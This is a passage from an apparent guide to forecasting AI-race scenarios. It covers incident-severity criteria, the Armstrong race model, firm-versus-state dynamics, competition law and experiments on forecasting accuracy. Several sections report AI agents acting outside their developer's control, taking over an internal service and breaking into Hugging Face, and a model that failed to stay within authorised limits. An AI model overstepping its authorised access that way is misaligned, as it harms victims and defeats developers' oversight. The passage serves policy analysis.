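Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and asked what evidence was available at different times. The result was "escalate" for five incidents, including a cyber-espionage campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude. It was "alert" for two, including an exposed database that held about 1.5 million access tokens for an AI agent platform. The other three were "discard". In one of those, OpenAI had allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded this case because AI had not helped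 cause the attack.

The fourth question matters most for harms that build up gradually. At the peak of one incident, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. A single image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, so a system that considers each image separately would never raise an alarm. Gomez and colleagues found this weakness in existing laws. They also criticise rules that apply only after harm is confirmed, thresholds that nobody can measure, and rules designed for single events. For continuous harms, they suggest responding to unusual increases, as banks do with fraud.

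The same team wrote and applied the test's criteria, and it acknowledges that other assessors might judge differently. The results for gradual harms also seem to depend on interpretation. The paper says the Grok images together reached level 4 or 5, but elsewhere says the incident did not reach level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical definitions.

The first question also causes a problem early in a crisis. The test discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. AI involvement is unconfirmed in the first turn of Robot Insurgency too, so strict assessors might discard an attack that later turns out to be the work of rogue agents. A provisional "alert" for suspected cases would be safer.

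The criteria give different results for the Hugging Face break-in depending on who has the evidence. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but the system could have been following a criminal's instructions. By 20 July, OpenAI knew that its own agents had acted outside its control, which is enough for immediate escalation. It arguably had grounds to escalate on 5 July, when it discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers usually see the early signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them.

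A scenario writer can use the same ideas to give the incident driver in the invented question measurable values. California's law on advanced AI counts an incident as critical if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Under those numbers, the 26 deaths in Robot Insurgency would not be enough by themselves. The EU's rules for financial firms use lower and more varied thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. The following levels are invented, but they combine several kinds of harm in a similar way:

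| Value | Test |
|---|---|
| Major harm | Incidents with the same cause lead within 30 days to at least 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, or the loss of an essential service to 100,000 people for 24 hours. |
| Near miss | None of these happens, but an AI system outside its developer's control gains administrator access to another organisation's systems or changes the settings of an essential service. |
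| No serious incident | Neither test is met. |

On the published evidence, the Hugging Face break-in is a near miss under this definition. So is the invented interference with the electricity network.

The break-in also exposes a problem with the probability tree for the 30-day halt. The tree allows 14 days for full disclosure. OpenAI named its models one day after recognising their role but took 37 days to publish its full report, so under the strict wording it failed to disclose promptly. A better test would be whether the developer had identified itself, named the victims it knew about and said whether the danger was continuing.

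The severity levels also affect the forecast. If break-ins like those of summer 2026 count as near misses, the tree's 0.6 chance of a serious incident may be too low. Raising only this number to 0.9 would increase the forecast from 17% to 23%. But a broader definition adds mostly milder incidents, which are less likely to make a firm withdraw a model for 30 days, so the forecaster also has to lower the chance of a halt after an incident. Otherwise the forecast will rise merely because the definition has changed.

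## Forecasting when the main actors are firms

Two companies handled the Hugging Face break-in largely on their own, and private developers made most of the decisions in 2026 about whether to pause or continue AI work. A scenario writer who treats a developer as a small country will get some of the developer's moves wrong, because a firm can run out of money, lose its engineers to a competitor or have to compensate the people it harms.

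### Firms and states compared

The table compares firms and states on nine drivers and lists evidence that an outsider can observe.

| Driver | What changes in the scenario | Evidence to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | A firm can do well in second place if customers keep paying. A state that wants military superiority may not accept second place. | Product launches and executives' bonus terms; defence budgets and military plans |
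| Sources of money | Investors can end a firm's race by refusing to fund it. A state can tax or borrow. | Revenue, funding rounds and loan terms; budget votes |
| Speed of decision | An executive can stop a model within a day. A legislature usually needs months, unless officials already have emergency powers. | Who may stop a training run; existing emergency laws |
| Number of rivals | Several firms may be close to the lead, so a pause by one leaves the others running. A race between states may have only two serious entrants. | Release dates and test scores; each country's stock of chips |
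| Secrecy | A firm has to show something to customers and investors, but can hide models it uses internally. A state can classify a whole project. | Safety reports and company filings; researchers who suddenly stop publishing |
| Legal liability | Victims can sue a firm. A state can often claim immunity. | Lawsuits, settlements and insurers' exclusions; laws that waive immunity |
| Staff who can leave | Engineers can take their knowledge to a rival. Security rules make it harder to leave a state project. | Resignations and hiring; clearance rules |
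| Merger or failure | A rival can disappear, and two rivals can become one. States rarely do either. | Cash reserves and takeover talks; joint projects between allies |
| Enforcing an agreement | Firms can use contracts and courts if the agreement is legal. States depend on inspection and the threat of retaliation. | Signed contracts and regulators' approval; inspection rights in treaties |

A firm may be unable to afford a long halt. In an invented example, a firm has $12 billion in cash, spends $3 billion a month and earns $2 billion a month, all from its best model. It can continue for 12 months before it needs new investors. If it withdraws the model for the first month, it uses $3 billion that month and $1 billion in each later month, so its cash lasts 10 months. The cost would be higher if some customers moved to a competitor for good. Stopping a training run costs much less in the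 short term, because existing models stay on sale. Firms will therefore probably halt training more readily than they withdraw products.

Liability has less effect on a firm that is close to failing. If a firm worth $1 billion causes $10 billion of damage, its owners lose at most the $1 billion, so they may risk a rushed release. If the firm fails, creditors can sell its chips and model weights. The scenario has to specify who buys them, because a sale to the leader would extend its lead, while a sale to a newcomer could add a rival.

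Staff who move to a rival can narrow a firm's lead without stealing anything. The risk of losing people they can't replace also restrains executives from ignoring safety concerns. The leaked memo in *AI 2027* is more plausible while OpenBrain is a private company than it would be inside a secret government project, where leakers could go to prison.

### A mathematical model of the race

Drivers also affect each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how capability, safety effort, hostility and the number of competitors combine.

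In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI is a success with probability *s* and a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own level of safety.

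A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means capability matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

The next step in the model is to find a Nash equilibrium for each of three levels of information. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

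In the no-information case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so they all choose the same safety level *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the higher chance of winning adds ε*es*/µ to the team's expected payoff. The cut also lowers that payoff by ε/*n*, because the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and if it wins, the risk of disaster is now ε higher. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*).

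When information is private, each team knows only its own capability *x*. It chooses *s* = *x*/*k*, capped at 1, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1, so weak teams take the most risk.

**Public information.** Every team knows every team's capability. The top team always wins, and it chooses safety *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would make winning worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try to catch up.

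The probability of disaster is then:

| Information | Formula | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − µ/(*en*) | µ < *en*; otherwise the risk is 0 |
| Private | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*) | µ < *k* |
| Private | *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) | µ ≥ *k* |
| Public | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | µ < *e* |
| Public | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) | µ ≥ *e* |

With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and µ = 1, the risk without information is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. With private information, *k* is 2 and the risk is 1 − 2/(3 × 2), or 67%. With public information it is 1 − 1/3, also 67%. The same formulas give the other rows below:

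| Teams | Enmity *e* | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Less enmity or a higher µ always lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. More teams usually raise the risk, except when information is private and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak, so the risk falls from 5% to 4%.

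In this model, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak or that a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. It doesn't follow that developers should hide their test scores. The model omits agreements between teams, and Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust such agreements need.

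### Which assumptions suit firms

The model's assumption of a finish line fits states better than firms. A firm that finishes second can still sell its product, and several developers with AI systems of similar strength already have paying customers. For a state, the prize might be lasting military superiority, though this is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could still protect a rival's nuclear deterrent, as well as others who expect espionage to make any advantage brief.

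Enmity is also probably higher between hostile states than between firms. Some governments might prefer a disaster to a rival's win, but the model excludes this because it caps *e*, the level of enmity, at 1.

A disaster in the model is equally bad for everyone, whoever causes it. That makes sense for human extinction, but in smaller disasters victims can sue the firm responsible, and its customers can leave while its rivals carry on. Suppose the team that causes a disaster loses an extra amount *L*. With two teams, full enmity, µ = 1 and no information, the equilibrium safety level becomes 0.5 + *L*/(1 + *L*), capped at 1. An *L* of 0.25 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.7 and cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 30%.

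*AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests two other changes to the model. One is to allow for the possibility that developers need some safety for their AI to work at all, in which case caution and speed conflict less than the model assumes. This matters especially for firms, since businesses won't pay for an agent that damages their files. The other change is to add a government regulator.

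If a regulator requires a safety level of at least 0.8 in the same two-team race, both teams choose exactly 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. Each team's expected value also rises, from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Firms in a race can therefore sincerely want a rule they would not follow alone. States have no regulator above them and would need a treaty with inspections instead.

The model also leaves out sabotage, which firms can't easily commit against each other without breaking the law. States have more freedom to sabotage their rivals. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive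 strikes to the game makes the competition worse.

Root finds that shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, could make cooperation possible. Suppose, as an invented example, that two cooperating states get 3 each and two saboteurs get 1 each, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Both states will choose sabotage. Now suppose that sabotage by either side creates a danger that lowers each state's payoff by 2. A lone saboteur then gets only 2, so a state that expects cooperation does better by cooperating. But a state that expects sabotage still does better by sabotaging, because it gets −1 instead of −2, so cooperation also requires some reason to trust the other side.

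### Races that change hands

In their study of Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish three kinds of race: companies racing each other, states racing through companies, and states racing each other directly.

In a race between companies, a government may be a customer or a regulator, and the developers decide when to release a model. When states race through companies, officials supply chips, money or protection from foreign buyers, and a chief executive who wants to stop has to consider what the government will do. In a direct race between states, officials run the projects and can keep it secret if they stop.

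A scenario must let control pass from a firm to a government, because the more important AI seems, the more reason a government has to take charge of it. If the writer fixes who has control at the start, the scenario can't include a chief executive losing the authority to stop a model.

The four scenarios in the 2023 paper by Pavel and colleagues show where such changes could lead. In "U.S. Companies Lead the Way", the government barely regulates developers and buys what they invent. In the takeover scenario, the United States and selected partners gain a monopoly over computing resources, data centres, advanced algorithms and talent. Other governments may then start their own programmes for fear of falling behind, turning a race between companies into a race between states. In the "Great Power Public-Private Consortium", governments and companies jointly develop AI and test whether it is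 trustworthy.

Control can also pass gradually. The stages below are invented, but each has a visible sign:

1. **The government becomes a major customer.** Its contracts make up a large share of the developer's revenue.
2. **It sets security conditions.** Employees need clearances, and officials inspect data centres.
3. **It can block a release.** The developer delays a finished model while it waits for permission.
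4. **It directs research.** Officials choose the projects, and the developer stops publishing results.

For the invented question about a 30-day halt, the third stage makes an ordered halt more likely. The fourth stage makes a "yes" answer less likely, even if halts become common, because only halts that someone acknowledges count.

### Who influences whom

Companies also influence the governments that might take control. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2026) describes technology companies as power brokers in the "AI race" between the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which shares an author with the paper, reports that leading technology firms have promoted the race through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued in an essay against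 AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese global dominance.

Firms can gain directly from this story. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the combination of economic and security goals a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them support from their own government and possibly others.

These sources support a claim about influence, and a firm can benefit from a true warning. But a developer's statement that China is racing is weak evidence of China's intentions and stronger evidence of what the developer wants from Washington. The statement can also become self-fulfilling if lobbying creates the fear that starts a race.

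There is also a serious case that states will dominate. Governments control borders, armies and the law, and can seize a company that becomes important enough. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Some writers they cite think whoever first develops superintelligence could take over the world. A government that believed this would be unlikely to leave decisions about superintelligence to a company's board.

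Rendall and colleagues also think a contest between states could be especially dangerous. Each state might automate military decisions to keep up with the other, and both could misjudge the balance of power because AI is hard to count. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise suggests that a race between governments could make war between great powers more likely than a race between private firms would. However, Rendall and colleagues regard a direct race as avoidable because, they say, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

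Whether firms or governments have more influence probably depends on timing. Firms have the most freedom while officials see AI as a valuable industry, and the least once officials see it as a weapon. A scenario covering the next 12 months can reasonably start with firms in charge, but one that runs to superintelligence needs a strong reason to keep them in charge.

### RAND's business and civil society games

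Most of the RAND crisis exercises described earlier put their players in a government. The "Business and Civil Society" scenario adds companies and other organisations to the discussion. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers both this scenario and an "Economic Crisis" scenario, with 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. Players included business and civil society leaders, former officials, AI policy experts and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia.

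Players repeatedly worried that a few companies with transformative AI could resist oversight, capture political processes and concentrate wealth. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could respond. This could weaken the state financially, because income tax revenue would fall as demand for public spending rose. A forecaster can use that sequence to explain how power might shift towards firms even if none of them defies the government.

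Players found no easy answer to competition with China. Rapid adoption of AI could cause unrest at home, while slower adoption could reduce U.S. economic and political influence. RAND recommends playbooks for dealing with dominant AI firms, with measures ranging from information-sharing to emergency intervention. It also recommends independent government tests of leading models.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* also covers 26 games, held between June 2025 and February 2026, and includes "Business and Civil Society". The two collections probably share some sessions, so they likely contain fewer than 52 separate games.

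*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses five tabletop exercises, interviews and published research to identify what organisations outside government could do. Large customers, investors and insurers could demand safety measures before they buy, invest or insure. Developers could set up separate risk functions and formal routes for raising an alarm. Smaller users of AI could at least name a responsible executive and make sure people can override important decisions.

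These proposals give a scenario writer more actors who can stop a harmful chain of events. In the invented "Ordered withdrawal" pathway, an insurer might have refused to cover Firm A's customers after Firm A cut its safety tests to two weeks. But the recommendations describe what these organisations could do, and a customer in a hurry may prefer the more capable model. Actual contracts and insurance terms would be better evidence of what they would do.

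### How competition law limits agreements

Developers that want to slow down together face a legal problem that states don't. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of many agreements, but they usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output without that analysis. A joint promise to stop training or releasing models could look like a limit on output, even if its purpose is safety.

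A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and a professional body can't decide otherwise for its members.

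European competition law also covers agreements about technology. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after finding that they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal standard. The EU can exempt agreements that improve products or technology, but the benefits must reach consumers, the restrictions must be necessary and substantial competition must remain. A narrow agreement to share safety tests would have a much better chance of exemption than an agreement to stop development.

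The law leaves firms other options. Each can pause on its own, even because it expects rivals to follow, as long as they haven't agreed to act together. Firms can also lobby jointly for a law that binds all of them. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements that give participants a defence against competition claims.

A forecaster who gives "mutual pause" a high probability should therefore include a step in which a government authorises the agreement or imposes the pause itself. Meetings between executives are weaker evidence of a coming pause than a request for legal clearance. One remedy that Armstrong and colleagues suggest is combining teams to reduce their number, but competition authorities can also block mergers.

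### Testing the comparison on 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the race model's prediction that, when information is public, a leader's safety level depends on its lead.

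The summer's break-ins made OpenAI and Anthropic more cautious. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

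In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this, according to the Indian news agency ANI. OpenAI then paused training for 11 days. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

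Then, in November, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new models.

A model of pure racing would have predicted the dropped pledge, the absence of binding commitments and the fact that existing products mostly stayed on sale, but not so many pauses among close rivals. The 11-day pause is weak evidence against the model, since a developer with a three-month lead would have given up about an eighth of that lead. Anthropic's six-week delay would have given up nearly half of such a lead, though outsiders can't verify the delay.

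Four other explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | After harming outsiders, a firm stops the activity that could harm more of them. | It fits the August pauses, but not Anthropic's November delay, which Amodei said no security incident had prompted. |
| Regulation | Firms offer voluntary measures to avoid or shape binding rules. | It fits the accord and the evaluator pledges, though the White House was not threatening strict rules. |
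| Reputation | Firms prefer visible measures, and rivals quickly copy them. | It fits Altman's promise and the publicity around the pauses, but a costly delay needs a further reason. |
| Safety concern | Firms stop the system that showed a problem until they have improved it. | It fits the shelved model and OpenAI's September pause, which it used to tighten security. |

Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's September claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and describe his administration's aim to remove regulatory barriers. So fear of new federal rules was probably not the main cause, although firms also have to consider other countries and future governments.

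Concern for safety best explains OpenAI's decisions, because those decisions followed specific failures and affected the systems involved. Commercial self-interest may have pointed the same way, since a model that ignores its limits is a poor product. Reputation probably explains more of the evaluator pledges, which place little burden on a developer until an evaluator reports something embarrassing. Racing helps explain why the pauses were short. To separate these motives, a forecaster could look for a pause that made a developer lose its lead, or for internal documents showing that a developer paused before anyone outside knew of a problem.

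The year's events can also be compared with Intelligence Rising, a game in which no team delayed deploying transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern. OpenAI did shelve a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of such a concern. But it could keep selling its earlier models, and releasing Astra would not have ended the race with a single winner, as deploying transformative AI does in the game. The case shows that firms sometimes wait when waiting does them little harm, but not what they would do if they thought the next model would decide the race.

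None of these decisions clearly meets the invented question's strict definition of a halt, so the tree's 0.4 chance of a halt after a promptly disclosed incident looks high. Halving it to 0.2 lowers the forecast from 17% to 11%.

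## What experiments show about accuracy

Supporters of scenario methods make three claims for them. The first is that a method predicts events. To test this, researchers collect forecasts from people who don't know the outcomes and compare their accuracy with another method's over many cases. The second is that a method improves its users' judgement, even if no scenario comes true. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to two groups, only one of which uses the method, and compare their answers to the same questions. The third is that a method leads to better decisions. This is the hardest to test because a single result doesn't show whether a decision was sensible, so researchers would need to compare the results of many decisions.

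In 1999 the New Zealand government split its electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private rival, wanted to know how the new competitors would behave, so its executives role-played the new companies' managers. The behaviour in the role-play differed so much from what the executives expected of the market that they ignored the forecast. A Contact manager later told Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, that the role-play had predicted what happened, as the company found out "to our cost". If he was right, the method predicted events but improved neither the executives' judgement nor their decisions.

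### Role-play, game theory and unaided judgement

One manager's memory is weak evidence. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting how real conflicts ended. Everyone received a description of the conflict, usually with the real names disguised, and a list of possible decisions. The first group, mostly students with no special knowledge of the subject, picked the decision they thought most likely. The second group were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result depends on one another's choices. Green emailed 558 addresses and received forecasts from 21 experts.

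The third group, also mostly students, acted out the conflict. Each player read one role, adopted it, and then read the description of the situation. Players formed groups with one person in each role and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within about an hour. They then matched their decision to the list. A forecast counted as correct if it matched what had happened.

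*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) used five of the original six conflicts and three new ones. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand financial support from the Dutch government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
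| American football players and team owners divide revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker tries to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One US telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers of a steel company argue about new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
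| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than game theorists, the chance of it beating them every time would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. Running several role-play groups and taking their most common decision helped even more. That decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer. The exception was the artists' protest, where most groups failed to predict that the government would give in.

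These results surprised people. Before hearing them, 77 academics, students, managers and others estimated each method's accuracy. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play by novices.

### How much weight the result can bear

Eight conflicts are a small sample, and Green did not choose them at random. The first three in the table had already been used by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher (not the Armstrong of the race model). Unaided judgement was correct 11% of the time in those three, compared with the 25% expected from chance, so they must have ended in ways that most readers found surprising. Surprising cases make unaided judgement look worse than it usually is. In the other five conflicts, role-play averaged 66% and unaided judgement 43%. That 23-point advantage is still large, but smaller than the 44 points in the first three.

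Green also dropped one of his original conflicts, between a drug company's board and users of one of its drugs, from the later comparison. Game theorists had done better than role-players on it, by 84% to 76%. Armstrong had argued for leaving it out because nobody played the drug's users, so the two sides never interacted. That is a fair reason, but he gave it after the results were known. Including the case, role-play averages 63% over nine conflicts, game theorists 37% and unaided judgement 31%, so the exclusion doesn't explain the main result.

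The lists of answers are a more serious problem. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list after the conflict had ended, so they could make sure it included the real decision. Someone forecasting an unresolved conflict can't do that. Green also asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, and for three of the conflicts, most of them thought no option fully matched the outcome. On this measure, role-play forecasts still scored 6.6 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for game theorists' forecasts and 4.1 for options picked at random.

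The comparison also tests game theorists more than game theory. Green found no sign that the experts had built formal models, and they spent an average of about 40 minutes on each conflict in the first study. Experts who took longer were no more accurate. In *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), Armstrong argued that the study's design favoured the game theorists and that role-play's real advantage was probably larger, but he was not a neutral judge because he had supplied much of the data. Green also conducted the follow-up with three new conflicts, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the method would carry more weight.

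*Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's thesis, reports that experts who used no formal method were, like students, correct only about a third of the time. Experts who systematically compared each conflict with similar past ones were correct 45% of the time, still well below the accuracy of role-play.

Green and Armstrong later tested a simpler alternative in *Role thinking* (2011). They asked people to consider each party's point of view without acting anything out, and accuracy stayed close to chance. Someone who writes pathways alone, working out every actor's next move, is doing much the same thing. Role-play seems to help because players interact and have to respond to offers or threats that someone else has thought of.

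### From a pay dispute to an AI race

Each of Green's conflicts led to one decision by a few parties, and informed observers could describe the situation just before that decision. Some steps in an AI race look similar. For example, in the invented "Ordered withdrawal" pathway, Firm A and the regulator could bargain over how long the model stays off the market, and six groups of players might well predict the result better than one analyst.

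A race is a chain of such decisions. If role-play predicted each of five successive decisions correctly 62% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get the whole chain right 0.62⁵, or about 9%, of the time. The later decisions would also depend on things that negotiation can't reveal, such as how fast models improve or whether a safety test works. In Intelligence Rising, the rules and dice determine these, so Green's results don't show that the game's endings are accurate.

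Role-play can also go wrong if the description of the situation is inaccurate. Green's players started from a real dispute, whereas players in a race set in 2029 start from one that a scenario writer invented. If the writer gets the balance of power wrong, even skilled players will work out the consequences of a situation that never arises. The method is therefore most trustworthy for decisions that real actors are about to take.

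The share of groups that choose an outcome does not give its probability either. If five of ten groups decide to withdraw a model, the chance of withdrawal is not necessarily 50%. The eight conflicts studied are far too few to show that outcomes chosen by half the groups happen half the time. A forecaster can use the split to move an estimate up or down, but should be reluctant to copy it into a probability tree.

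### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Role-play and written scenarios both ask people to picture events in detail, which can distort their probability estimates. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning then rated a Carter victory as more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of its win-loss record were no different.

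Carter did win, so imagining his victory had moved students towards the right answer. This was luck, because imagining it had given them no new information. Carroll asked some students to explain the event as well as imagine it, but this made no further difference.

Carroll's explanation is the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Kitzmann and Mistele's *The Availability Heuristic* describes a well-known demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which more than two-thirds of participants thought that R was more common as the first letter of English words than as the third, although the reverse is true. Words are easier to search for by their first letter, so words that start with R come to mind more easily. Similarly, someone who has spent a week writing a story about a stolen AI model can easily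 imagine the theft, and so may judge it more likely.

The effect can also be reversed. In another experiment that Kitzmann and Mistele describe, people who recalled 12 occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six, and this seems to be because finding 12 was hard. A group told to invent 12 routes to a halt might therefore judge a halt unlikely just because the last few routes were hard to think of.

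Carroll's students imagined one outcome each. Scenario planners usually write several, partly hoping that the stories will balance each other. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this with political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). One question, asked when Quebec was debating independence, was whether Canada would break up. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, which added up to 1.0. They then considered more detailed branches, with different election results, referendum votes and economic conditions. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the branch probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

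Tetlock's "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, did worst. They normally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. But the foxes' probabilities rose to a total of 2.09 because they saw some merit in nearly every branch, while hedgehogs dismissed the branches that did not fit their theory. Econlib (2006) adds that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most prone to this error. This is worrying for AI scenarios, because the people who write them tend to be specialists who take unusual possibilities seriously.

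Econlib also reports that the exercise, which covered the Japanese economy as well as Canada, led experts to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. This finding depends on the choice of questions, whereas probabilities that total 1.58 are wrong whatever happens. Canada stayed together, so anything that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to reduce accuracy. A question about the collapse of the Soviet Union might have given the opposite result.

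### Remedies for inflated probabilities

When Tetlock made the experts adjust their probabilities to add up to one, the foxes' accuracy still fell to the hedgehogs' level. An invented example shows how this adjustment spreads the error without removing it. Suppose an expert gives a country a 0.9 chance of staying together and a 0.1 chance of breaking up. She then considers five ways it could break up and gives each a probability of 0.13, for a total of 0.65. Together with the original 0.9, this makes 1.55. Dividing everything by 1.55 brings the total back to one, but the chance of a break-up is now 0.42, about four times her first estimate.

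It is safer to estimate the probability of the whole outcome first and then divide it among the pathways. For the invented question about a 30-day halt, the forecaster would write down a probability for "yes" before drafting any pathways, and would later change it only for a reason they could state, such as a new law. It also makes sense to write the "no" pathways in as much detail as the "yes" ones. Both steps follow from the mechanism, though Tetlock's experiment did not test either.

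Training has a better record. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues ran a randomised experiment within a forecasting contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). In the first year, they assigned 1,593 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. The training took about 45 minutes. They also varied whether people worked alone, saw others' forecasts or worked in teams.

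Scenario training taught people to think of new futures and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and giving probabilities that add up to more than one. Probability training taught them to start from the frequency of similar past events, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

Mellers and colleagues scored the forecasts by their squared distance from what happened, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The table gives average first-year scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

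| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

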